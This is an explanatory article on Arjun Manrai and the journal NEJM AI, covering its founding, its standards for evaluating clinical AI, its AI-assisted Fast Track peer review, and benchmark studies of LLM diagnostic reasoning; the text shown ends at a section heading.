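# Arjun Manrai, NEJM AI and how clinical artificial intelligence should be evaluated

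## How NEJM AI was founded and what Manrai did there

Arjun Manrai, usually known as Raj, is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and senior deputy editor of *NEJM AI*, a monthly journal about clinical artificial intelligence (AI). NEJM Group, the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), launched the journal in December 2023. Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that informs or carries out part of a patient's care, such as a program that looks for tumours in a scan or one that suggests a diagnosis. Doctors already use such software, but finding out whether their patients do better as a result is much harder. Journal editors have some influence over the answer because they choose which studies to publish and how much the authors may claim.

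Manrai is a researcher, not a physician. According to his faculty page, Harvard Medical School's *Arjun (Raj) Manrai*, he studied physics at Harvard College and then earned a PhD in bioinformatics and integrative genomics from a joint Harvard-MIT program. His laboratory applies machine learning and statistics to medical decisions, and several of its papers concern formulas far simpler than modern AI. One, in NEJM, examined the effects of adjusting lung-function equations for a patient's race. Another, in JAMA, projected how eligibility for statins and blood-pressure drugs would change under a new set of equations for cardiovascular risk. A risk equation is a small algorithm, and changing it can alter many people's treatment before anyone has followed them to see how they fare, a concern that also applies to AI software. The group now also works on the safety and reproducibility of medical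 AI and on its use in diagnosis, the subject of a 2026 study in *Science* that Manrai co-authored.

### A journal its editor first refused to start

Isaac Kohane, the editor-in-chief of NEJM AI, chairs Manrai's department at Harvard. He is a pediatric endocrinologist with a PhD in computer science, and he was working on medical AI in the 1980s. In December 2025 he told Doug Flora, an oncologist who also edits a journal, that Jeffrey Drazen and Eric Rubin, successive editors-in-chief of NEJM, had approached him six or seven years earlier about starting an AI journal. He answered, "Absolutely not!" He thought the research of the time would mostly interest other AI researchers and not practising physicians, as he explained again in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026). Instead, he joined NEJM's editorial board to help with the AI papers it was receiving.

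Kohane changed his mind because of image recognition. By the time Drazen and Rubin asked again, convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to reading images, had spread further into medicine, and he thought clinicians would now want to read about them. He explained this to Manrai and Andrew Beam, the journal's other founding deputy editor, in *Medicine as a Knowledge Processing Discipline with Dr. Zak Kohane* (2024), an episode of the journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds.

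Preparations for NEJM AI were already under way in October 2022, when Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, let Kohane try GPT-4 months before its release. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on an LLM. Kohane typed in hard questions from his own specialty and got correct answers, along with some impertinent disagreement about diagnoses, which he told Flora he enjoyed. He then told Drazen and Rubin that they needed to see it. ChatGPT therefore did not prompt the founding of NEJM AI, but it made the new journal's subject much larger.

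Kohane has given two conflicting dates for his change of mind. He told Flora it happened in 2020, but in the 2026 interview he said it was about three and a half years earlier, which would be early 2023. The later date can't be right. NEJM Group's podcast *NEJM AI Grand Rounds* was already running in December 2022, and one of its hosts recalled discussing the journal over Scotch in Kohane's backyard the winter before that. These recollections only narrow the date to roughly between 2020 and early 2022.

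Beam, Drazen and colleagues (2023) announced a series of NEJM articles on AI and a new journal, to launch in 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an editorial published on March 30, 2023. Its six signatories included Manrai and Kohane. Harvard Medical School publicized Kohane's appointment as inaugural editor-in-chief, and by July Manrai and Beam were signing as deputy editors. NEJM Group formally launched the journal on December 12, 2023, with a press release, *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), which directed readers to several editorials, including Kohane's *Injecting Artificial Intelligence into Medicine*. The journal's first volume is for 2024.

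### What the editors wanted from it

On the podcast, Kohane summed up the journal's mission as a practical question: "which of these widgets is clinical grade?" The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes AI devices, but he thought its processes left a large gap. They carry over poorly from one hospital to another, cope badly with changes in medical practice, and do not compare competing products. A hospital choosing between two authorized programs therefore learns little from their authorization.

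At the launch, NEJM Group quoted Kohane as promising to apply the flagship journal's standards in deciding which AI tools were ready for use. By then, Manrai had signed a more exact statement with Kohane, Rubin, Beam and the executive editor Charlotte Haug, in the letter that opens NEJM Group's *AI & Machine Learning in Medicine* (2023), a collection of reprinted articles. They wrote that evidence of a tool's safety and effectiveness must come from "randomized controlled trials designed to test the tool against an established standard." This is stricter than the March editorial, whose signatories wrote only that new applications would "generally" have to meet the standards for other medical technologies.

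For example, the easiest way to test a program meant to warn hospital staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a retrospective study, which runs the program on records of past care. Researchers count how many of the sepsis cases it would have flagged, and how early. But nobody acted on those warnings, so the count doesn't show whether nurses would have believed them or whether more patients would have lived. The records may also differ from those at the next hospital. The March editorial warned of this "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use.

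A prospective trial is planned in advance and follows patients or clinicians while the tool is in use, so its results include the effect of ignored alarms. A favourable result can still mislead, because the wards that volunteered to try the tool may have been better run, or deaths from sepsis may have been falling anyway. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is a prospective trial that addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the tool. With enough patients, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so if one does better, the tool is the likely reason.

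Suchi Saria, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and founded a company that makes sepsis-detection software, made part of this case in August 2026 as a guest on NEJM Group's podcast *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*. According to the episode summary, she described a strong retrospective model as only the starting point, to be followed by prospective validation, and then by getting physicians to adopt the tool and monitoring what it does.

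The July letter sets out what it takes to show that a tool works, but it does not limit the journal to publishing trials. According to its statement of aims, which the university library copied into Johns Hopkins' *New medical resource for all JHU*, the journal aims to pair "pre-clinical" and clinical articles so that researchers who never see patients and clinicians each get the context they lack. In drug development, pre-clinical work is what happens before anyone gives the drug to a person. In NEJM AI, the category includes breakthrough technology that has not reached a clinical trial. The journal also publishes first-person accounts of what went wrong or right when a hospital installed a particular system.

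Another category covers data sets, benchmarks and protocols. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. If two laboratories test their models on the same 300 cases and score the answers the same way, they can compare their results, which is rarely possible when each picks its own cases. NEJM AI makes its benchmark data sets free to use, and Kohane said on the podcast that they let other researchers move faster. Like a retrospective study, though, a benchmark does not involve patients who are currently being treated.

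Speed matters to Kohane because of his first night as a doctor, when he spent about twelve hours in a newborn intensive care unit pumping oxygen by hand for a baby whose blood was bypassing its lungs. The baby died. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that two months later, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body was approved next door, after trials had shown that it worked for that very condition. Kohane calls himself an "unapologetic accelerationist" but also says that good ideas have to be tested. These positions are harder to reconcile than he makes it sound. Everyone was waiting for the trial that would have saved that baby, and an editor who insists on RCTs for software that its makers revise every few months is also asking for a long wait.

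### Manrai's part

Manrai and Beam were both postdocs in Kohane's laboratory, where they sat in neighbouring cubicles until noise complaints got them separated. When Kohane approached them about the journal, Beam recalled, he "could not have said yes faster." The ties are close, as Manrai's editor-in-chief is also his former mentor and the head of his department. The March editorial acknowledged that the pool of people with the right knowledge was still small, which may partly explain these ties.

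Manrai was a deputy editor from the beginning, and Harvard Medical School now lists him as senior deputy editor. His documented work for the journal starts with the March 2023 editorial, which six people signed, and the July 2023 letter, which five signed. Because he was one of several signatories, both texts are good evidence of what he was willing to endorse but don't reliably show which ideas began with him. Public documents also do not show which of the journal's rules he drafted, including the later requirement to register trials in advance and the Fast Track review process.

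On the podcast, Manrai speaks in his own name. In the trailer that NEJM Group released on December 5, 2022, he looked forward to an "AI enabled future in medicine that rests on strong clinical evidence." The first full episode, with the geneticist and cardiologist Euan Ashley, came out ten days later, a year before the journal launched. Early interviews often focused on how a tool gets from the laboratory to a clinic. Michael Abramoff, for instance, described the path of his software for diabetic eye disease, the first device that the FDA authorized to work without a physician. In the January 2024 episode, Kohane joked that the two hosts were the most famous part of NEJM AI. As an interviewer, though, Manrai mostly draws out his guests' opinions, and their views on evidence are not necessarily his.

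By July 2025, when Manrai interviewed him for NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Can AI Accelerate Science* (2025), Beam had become chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, where he was building an AI system that generates scientific hypotheses and tests them. He still co-hosts the podcast with Manrai, according to its home page, which lists episodes up to October 21, 2026. He was still a deputy editor of NEJM AI in November 2024, when Wolters Kluwer's sales brochure *NEJM AI on Ovid* (2024) quoted him predicting that the journal would be the "journal of record" for what works in medical AI and what doesn't. Whether he still holds that title is less clear. His biography on the podcast page is out of date, since it places him at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and describes the journal as "coming soon."

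### Company expertise and company money

The March 2023 editorial had provided for an editor holding a senior post at an AI company. Beam and colleagues pointed out that companies might be the only ones with the resources to advance the largest models, and that often only a handful of developers knew how a given model behaved. A rule against financial interests would have excluded the people who understood the software best. The editors therefore declined to restrict "authorship and editorial control" to people without relevant financial ties, and chose transparency and disclosure instead.

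The same issue of NEJM, for example, carried a report on the benefits, limits and risks of GPT-4 whose first author was Lee, of Microsoft, which had a partnership with OpenAI, the model's maker. Lee also co-wrote a book about GPT-4 with Kohane, and he was the guest on Manrai and Beam's podcast the day before the editorial appeared. By January 2024 Microsoft was sponsoring that podcast, along with the health-technology companies Viz.ai and Lyric. Nothing suggests that the sponsorship bought the coverage. Still, readers can learn from a disclosure only that an interest exists, not what effect it had, so they have to take a fair amount on trust.

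In early 2023 the editors had a decent reply to this worry. Hardly anyone outside the companies had used GPT-4, so the alternative was commentary from people who hadn't. That reply is weaker now that outsiders can test most leading models themselves. Still, eight of the podcast's ten guests between January and October 2026 held posts at companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the medical-records firm Epic.

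Corporate sponsors also pay part of the cost of the journal and its events, according to the statement of aims that Johns Hopkins reproduced. The statement refers readers to a separate sponsorship framework for NEJM AI. The *Editorial Policies* of NEJM Clinician, a sister publication, state that no outside organization has any influence over what its editors cover or how they present it. NEJM Clinician gives that assurance for itself, not for NEJM AI, which has chosen to let people with financial ties serve as editors.

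## What the journal asks of a study and how it reviews one

Disclosures let readers see who stands to gain from a paper. NEJM AI's other requirements are about the study itself. They start with the article type the authors choose, because each type of article has to show something different.

Original research has to report a finding. According to the journal's statement of aims, as copied by Johns Hopkins, the category includes clinical trials of AI, new medical applications and "other rigorous evaluations of medical AI." A randomized controlled trial with thousands of patients and a test on stored scans can both count as original research, so readers have to look at a study's design to judge how strong its evidence is. The journal asks case studies of a single hospital's installation to describe challenges and lessons, and does not require proof that patients did better.

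A paper about a dataset, a benchmark or a protocol may contain no medical finding. Suppose a hospital spends two years collecting 10,000 heart ultrasounds, which its cardiologists then label. A paper describing the scans would look insubstantial next to a trial, and a laboratory that expected a rejection might not share them. Because such papers have their own category, they can be judged on usefulness, including where the scans came from, how often the cardiologists disagreed and whether outsiders can get the files. The protocols in this category are study designs that other researchers could adapt for their own trials. In October 2025, NEJM AI (2025) announced a new benchmark of clinical reasoning in LLMs under this heading. The remaining types, such as reviews, perspectives and policy articles, mostly explain or comment on existing work.

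### Registering a trial before it starts

The journal also requires preregistration for any clinical trial of AI that begins enrolling after January 1, 2025. Researchers must enter the trial's design and outcomes in a public registry before they enrol the first patient. Drazen and Haug set this requirement in a 2024 editorial, which Manrai did not sign. The registry must meet the World Health Organization's specification or supply data to the WHO's own platform, which pools trial records from around the world. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, qualifies.

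One fault this prevents is outcome switching. Researchers testing a sepsis alert might record deaths, days in hospital, time to antibiotics, transfers to intensive care and half a dozen other outcomes. Suppose they count a difference as real whenever chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With ten independent outcomes, a useless alert has about a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the paper presents that one as the main result and leaves out the others, the alert seems to work. Readers can detect the switch by checking the paper against a dated public record of what the researchers planned to measure.

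Registration also reveals trials that are never published. A company whose product fails has little reason to publish, and readers who see only the successes will overrate the field. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes a search of ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019 that found 316 AI trials. Of these, 62 were complete, but only seven had published results. Some of the other 55 were probably still awaiting publication, but without the registry few outsiders would have known they existed. Unpublished results matter more because the field has few trials. Of the 710,800 trials of all kinds registered between January 2010 and August 2023, a keyword search followed by manual screening finds only 2,669 that tested AI-enabled medical devices.

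Suppose a hospital wants to test its sepsis alert. It registers the trial on February 3, 2025, names deaths within 30 days as the primary outcome (the main result by which the trial will be judged), and enrols its first patient on March 3. NEJM AI can consider the paper. If the hospital had enrolled that patient in February and registered the trial in June, the journal could not consider it, however well the staff had run the trial, because they could have looked at four months of results before deciding what to measure. This rule would not apply to a trial that started enrolling in December 2024, though leading medical journals have had a general registration rule for clinical trials since 2005.

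Now suppose the hospital registered on time, with deaths as the primary outcome. The alert made no difference to deaths, which were 8% in both groups, but patients did get antibiotics 40 minutes sooner, and the manuscript presents this as the main result. An editor who checks the registry will see that the manuscript switched the primary outcome, and can reject the paper or make the authors lead with the deaths. The trial is still eligible because it was registered on time, but it counts as one that failed on its primary outcome and found something promising on a secondary one.

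None of this reaches retrospective studies or benchmarks. They enrol nobody, so their authors can still try twenty analyses and publish the best.

### What a trial report should say about the software

Reports of AI trials need details that reports of drug trials don't. A registry entry may list a "sepsis alert" without identifying which one, and a vendor can update the program halfway through a trial, whereas a drug's formula stays the same.

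Liu and colleagues wrote CONSORT-AI, a checklist of what to report in a randomized controlled trial (RCT) of AI. It builds on CONSORT 2010, a list of 25 items that the report of any RCT should contain, such as how the researchers chose the sample size and who knew which patient was in which group. The group started with 29 candidate items for AI and put them to 103 researchers, editors, regulators, patients and others, who proposed 12 more. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham, England, and voted to add 14 items, each supported by at least 80% of them.

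A paper on the sepsis alert would have to state which version of the algorithm ran, how it obtained its data, and what happened when a blood test was missing or plainly wrong. A program that skips every patient with incomplete records can look more accurate than it is, so the checklist requires separate inclusion criteria for the data and for the patients.

Several CONSORT-AI items require authors to report how people worked with the software, including whether staff helped prepare the data, what skill they needed, what the program showed them and how this entered into decisions. If a specialist nurse screened every alarm before it reached a doctor, the trial tested the program plus the nurse, and a hospital that buys only the program should not expect the same result. CONSORT-AI also asks for an analysis of errors. If an alert catches 85% of sepsis cases, most of the cases it misses could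 still be in dialysis patients, whose blood tests are abnormal anyway. Authors only have to state whether and how others can get access to the code, so "no access" is an acceptable answer.

NEJM AI's statement of aims promises NEJM Group's usual standards of peer review. It names no rule on sharing data or code and no reporting guideline, not even CONSORT-AI, which Beam and Haug both helped write.

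Early compliance with CONSORT-AI was poor. Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* summarizes a review in JAMA Network Open that found only 41 published RCTs comparing AI tools with standard care, against more than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine over a decade. None of the 41 met every item on the checklist, partly because it came out in September 2020 and many of these trials must have been designed earlier. The finding is now dated, and the checklist covers only reporting. A trial with a badly chosen outcome can satisfy all 14 items if its report describes that choice fully.

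### Authors who write with an LLM

Kohane later recalled that when NEJM AI was starting up, *Science* barred authors from using AI to write their papers. His editorial board, which included many AI researchers, told him to allow it as long as authors declared it. The computer scientist Daphne Koller and several colleagues, including Manrai, argued for this policy in a launch editorial, *Why We Support and Encourage the Use of Large Language Models in NEJM AI Submissions*.

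Kohane argues that the journal publishes scientific results, not literature, so it matters little who or what polished the sentences if authors stand behind the science. He also thinks allowing LLMs is fairer to researchers who are not native English speakers. They have long been at a disadvantage, and an LLM gives them the help with phrasing that others could get from a colleague.

The journal's current rule is less encouraging about the use of AI. Manusights' *NEJM's AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, reports that NEJM AI now uses the same wording as NEJM. Authors must disclose any use of AI to produce the work and describe it in both the cover letter and the submission. They must review and edit whatever the AI produced, and they cannot list a chatbot as an author. Manusights notes that the journal's pages do not encourage the use of AI, but the journal still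 permits it, and Kohane was still defending that permission in December 2025.

Disclosure depends on authors' honesty. In April 2026, according to Manusights, NEJM retracted a clinical image after its authors said they had altered it with an AI tool. An author who kept quiet might not be caught, as Kohane showed at a congress on peer review in 2025. He presented data suggesting that journals were more likely to retract papers by highly cited authors, then admitted that he had made the data up with GPT-5. After several tries, it had produced figures that supported the hypothesis and passed every statistical test he applied. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers were consistent would have approved them.

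### The seven-day review

Editors have trouble finding reviewers of any kind. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, write in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026) that journals often approach 30 or 40 people to get two reviews. Kohane complains that in fast-moving fields a paper can take six months or a year to appear, by which time its model may be obsolete.

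NEJM AI's answer is Fast Track, which Manrai, Ouyang, Hogan and Kohane described in the editorial *Accelerating Science with Human + AI Review*. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about AI and peer review, dates the editorial to November 26, 2025. Manrai is its first author, so it is a better guide to his own views on reviewing than the 2023 editorials, which had many authors.

Authors could not apply. The editors searched preprints, which are papers posted publicly before journal review, and picked trials they thought they would probably publish. According to the development blog of the Alignment journal, a planned journal of AI safety research, several editors had to agree before a paper went forward. The editors then wrote to the authors and offered a decision within seven days if they let AI review the paper. Consent matters because *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, guidance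 from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), forbids editors to put a manuscript into an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors permit it. There is less to keep confidential with a preprint, since it is already public.

Each paper got three reviews, one from a human editor and one each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models of OpenAI and Google at the time. The editors questioned the models at length, especially about the statistics. The editorial board then discussed the paper, made the decision and passed on recommendations from both models for the revision. Afterwards the journal published the prompts and the models' responses in an appendix, so outsiders can judge how much the good advice depended on the editors' questions.

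The first two papers were RCTs of ambient AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Kohane said that the human editor recommended publication with minor revisions, while one model focused on the statistics and the other on whether the results would hold elsewhere. He said neither model made a mistake. The Alignment journal reports that the models found weak justifications of sample size and gaps in how randomization was described, some of which human reviewers had missed.

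That is good work for a week, but the test was lenient because the editors had chosen papers that they expected to accept, and they accepted both. A model that recommended accepting every paper would have matched their decisions equally well. To learn whether Fast Track can stop a bad paper, the journal would have to run it on submissions that its ordinary reviewers had rejected, or plant errors in good papers and count how many the models found.

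### How good the AI reviews are

NEJM AI published evidence on this question well before it tried the method. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave researchers feedback from GPT-4 on their own papers, and 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful. 82.4% found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers, but that can be a low standard because some reviewers give poor feedback.

Later studies looked at the reviews themselves. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an experienced editor score 35 reviews of papers submitted to the BMJ, 25 written by LLMs and ten by people. The LLMs averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the people averaged 2.70. These preliminary figures come from only five submissions and one editor's ratings. A fluent, well-organized review may also score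 well with an editor who hasn't checked whether its criticisms are true.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had backed it with evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had raised.

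The comparison favours the models in one respect, because Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, including typos and quibbles. A human reviewer asked for only their five best points would presumably score higher too. The models also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They lost track of material in long supplements, misunderstood the conventions of a subfield and exaggerated small faults. All 82 papers had been published, so the study, like Fast Track, can't show how the models treat a paper that deserves rejection.

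NEJM AI uses two models, but a second model adds less than a second person would. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, and two humans in only 3%. GPT-5 and Gemini did focus on different things in the two scribe trials, but two papers are too few to show that they usually would.

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a computer science conference that gave an AI review, without a score, to all 22,977 papers under full review. According to the Alignment journal, 46.6% of the reviewers surveyed said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 13.8% changed their evaluation because of it. The AI was good at finding technical errors but poor at judging whether a paper was new or important.

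An AI reviewer can list a dozen trivial faults in a paper and still recommend accepting it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier reports that reviewers who used AI carelessly gave inflated scores and generic comments. But human decisions are an unreliable standard for judging AI reviewers. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently, in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

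Besides accuracy, Zimmer and Bousquet worry that models trained on past papers will favour fashionable, much-cited work over negative results, and that nobody can audit why a model flagged something. In medicine, the bias against negative results would undo part of the purpose of trial registration. A registry can show that an alert failed, but journal editors still have to be willing to publish that result.

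Kohane replies that an experienced editor should stay in charge for the near future, correcting the models' errors and using what they find. Roy Perlis, who edits JAMA's AI channel, divides the work similarly. In Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor’s Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), he would let AI confirm that a team followed its own protocol, but he wants people to judge whether the work is new and useful to readers.

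In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, his abstract for the 2025 congress, Kohane predicted that AI would write better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers. If he is right, journals will ask fewer people to review, but reviewing is partly how researchers become the experienced editors he wants to keep.

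## Testing a model on cases before it reaches patients

Reviewers can check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its test, but only after the researchers have chosen the test. Diagnostic models are usually tested on written cases with known answers, so a wrong answer harms no patient. The result depends on where the cases come from, which doctors the model is compared with, whether the graders know which answers are the model's, and whether the model saw the answers in training.

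Manrai is one of the senior authors of *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which *Science* published on April 30, 2026. He and his colleagues handled these choices in several ways. They tested o1-preview and o1, LLMs that OpenAI released in late 2024, on five sets of written cases and on the records of real emergency patients.

### Five sets of written cases

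The hardest cases were clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from NEJM. A CPC is a difficult real case published with an expert's reasoning and the confirmed diagnosis, and researchers have tested computers on them since the 1950s. For each of 143 CPCs, o1-preview produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Two physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the right answer) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). The list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

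The model's training data may have included some of these cases and their answers. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its performance on cases from before and after the date when that data ended. The model solved 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. But those percentages imply that there were only 34 newer cases, too few to rule out a real drop of 20 percentage points.

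Unpublished cases are a better safeguard against memorization. One test used six cases that have been kept private for this reason since a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual references. With only six cases, even that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

Another 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. For these, graders used a ten-point scale to score how well each write-up explained its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, while attending physicians, who have finished their training, got full marks on 28 of 80. But the model was not significantly better than the physicians at listing the dangerous conditions a doctor must not miss, which probably matters more to the patient than a well-argued note.

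In five further cases, the task was to decide what to do next for a patient. The model scored 89%, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using ordinary references. The last five cases required estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and its estimates varied much less than those of 553 clinicians.

Most of these physician baselines came from earlier studies. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the paper, allenlimd objects that the earlier physicians had different cases and different graders. The objection about cases is mostly wrong, since the model got the same cases as the physicians in several experiments. The one about graders is fair, because doctors grading answers that all come from one model can't be blind to the source, and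 they may be more or less generous than whoever graded the physicians' answers years before.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency study fixed this by having the same graders score the model and the physicians. It used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians read each record as it stood at three points: triage, where a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each gave up to five possible diagnoses at every point.

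Models and doctors write differently, so software first reduced every answer to a plain ranked list with the abbreviations spelled out. Two other attending physicians then graded the lists and tried to tell who had written each one. The first chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the second for 94.4%. The blinding was good but not perfect, because the first grader's guesses were apparently right more than nine times in ten.

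The table shows how many of the 76 diagnoses were exact or very close, meaning a Bond score of 4 or 5.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

With 76 patients, the model's triage score of 67.1% has a standard error of √(0.671 × 0.329 / 76), or about 5.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting twice that gives a rough 95% interval of 56% to 78%. Physician 1's 55.3% falls just below the interval, but that doesn't establish which was better. The physician's score is uncertain too, and both were scored on the same patients, so an easy case would tend to raise both scores.

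A fair comparison of the model and a physician uses only the cases that one solved and the other missed. The model solved 51 cases and Physician 1 solved 42. Suppose the model solved nine that the physician missed, and the physician solved none that the model missed. Between two equally good diagnosticians, a split that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time (2 × 0.5⁹). If instead the model alone solved 24 and the physician alone solved 15, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues had the case-by-case results needed to tell these situations apart. In their regression, the differences were significant at triage and at the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission.

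The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail. Its emergency study had 79 cases. The *Science* paper has 76, with slightly different percentages, and its title omits "Superhuman". According to the preprint, the two graders had also written the answer key, after reading each patient's full record and follow-up visits. The hospital went on to admit every patient in the sample, so the study can't show how often the model would suspect something serious in a person who could safely have gone home.

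### What the physicians were missing

The two physicians never met these patients, so the model was compared with doctors reading a chart. The physicians and the model got the same text, which made the comparison fair but meant that the physicians could not see a patient sweating or hear how breathless they were. All the patients came from one hospital. The task was to name a disease, whereas much of an emergency doctor's work is deciding what to do first and where the patient should go.

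The model also worked alone, which it would not do in most hospitals. The earlier studies that supplied the baselines suggest that adding a doctor may not improve its results. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself on the six unpublished cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly higher than those who could not. The *Science* paper therefore ends with a call for prospective trials.

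*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a more demanding test of a newer diagnostic system, the company's MAI-DxO. Microsoft published the study in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Physicians and MAI-DxO had to ask questions and order tests to get the facts of a simulated case. The system solved 83% of very hard NEJM cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system solved 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the patients were still simulated, but the old objection that the machine is given every fact doesn't apply here.

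### A century of cases as a benchmark

A single score for the final diagnosis also fails to show where a model goes wrong. Manrai's laboratory built a benchmark called CPC-Bench to find this out, and a system to go with it. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes both. CPC-Bench draws on 7,102 CPCs published since 1923 and has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. For example, one task presents a case one event at a time, and another requires the model to find the paper that supports a medical claim.

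There were too many answers to grade by hand, so another LLM, GPT-4.1, graded the diagnoses. It agreed with physicians' grades 86% of the time, which is adequate for comparing models with very different scores but less so for those with similar scores.

The system, Dr. CaBot, imitates the expert who presents a CPC. It finds two similar old cases to use as models of style, searches about 1.6 million abstracts, and writes a discussion with citations. It can also narrate slides, including "uh" and "um". Running on OpenAI's o3, CaBot answered 81% of the text questions correctly, five points more than o3 alone. The search helped most with citations. CaBot had the right paper among its first ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 alone. With images it scored 68%, barely more than o3. When o3 had just the first event of a case, its list included the right diagnosis only 27% of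 the time.

Buckley and colleagues also showed five physicians pairs of discussions, one written by CaBot and one by the original NEJM expert. The physicians identified the source correctly in 26% of trials. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they could apparently tell the texts apart but tended to mistake CaBot's for the expert's. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher. The developers had tuned CaBot to write like a published expert, so the physicians' guesses are better evidence of the quality of its prose than of its medicine.

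A later revision of the paper adds 72 patients whom doctors had referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. Working from the referral letters, CaBot named the right broad category of disease in 69% of cases. Some letters apparently mentioned the diagnosis, so the 69% partly measures how well CaBot picks out a suspicion that somebody had already written down. Checking training dates would not reveal this kind of leak. In a subset of 26 patients whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, the figure was 38%. Even that is useful, since years of investigation had failed to explain these patients' illnesses.

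### Changing a diagnosis by the right amount

Diagnosis also involves revising an opinion as results arrive. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, led a benchmark study of this skill with Manrai as a co-author. NEJM AI published it in 2025 as a datasets and benchmarks paper. The study used script concordance testing, a method from medical education. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or plan, receives one new fact, and judges how much it should raise or lower the likelihood of that diagnosis or plan.

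There is often no single right answer, so the score depends on how many experts on a panel chose the same answer. In the usual scheme, if 12 experts say a result makes pneumonia somewhat less likely and 6 say it changes nothing, the first answer earns full credit and the second earns half. An answer that no expert gave earns nothing.

The benchmark has 750 such questions. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the best of ten models, o3, scored 67.8%. The models matched medical students on several of the tests but not senior residents or attending physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, while o1-preview, the newer model that did so well on the written cases in *Science*, scored only 58.2%.

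McCoy and his colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models made large shifts where experts made small ones. They also treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. A CPC can't reveal this fault because nearly every odd detail in a good teaching case is there for a reason.

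Because an expert panel sets the scoring, a model that weighed the evidence correctly would lose points wherever the panel was wrong. The human test-takers trained in the same tradition as the panel, so they may share its errors. But this can't easily explain why the models so often reacted to facts that should have made no difference.

### Exam questions and missing information

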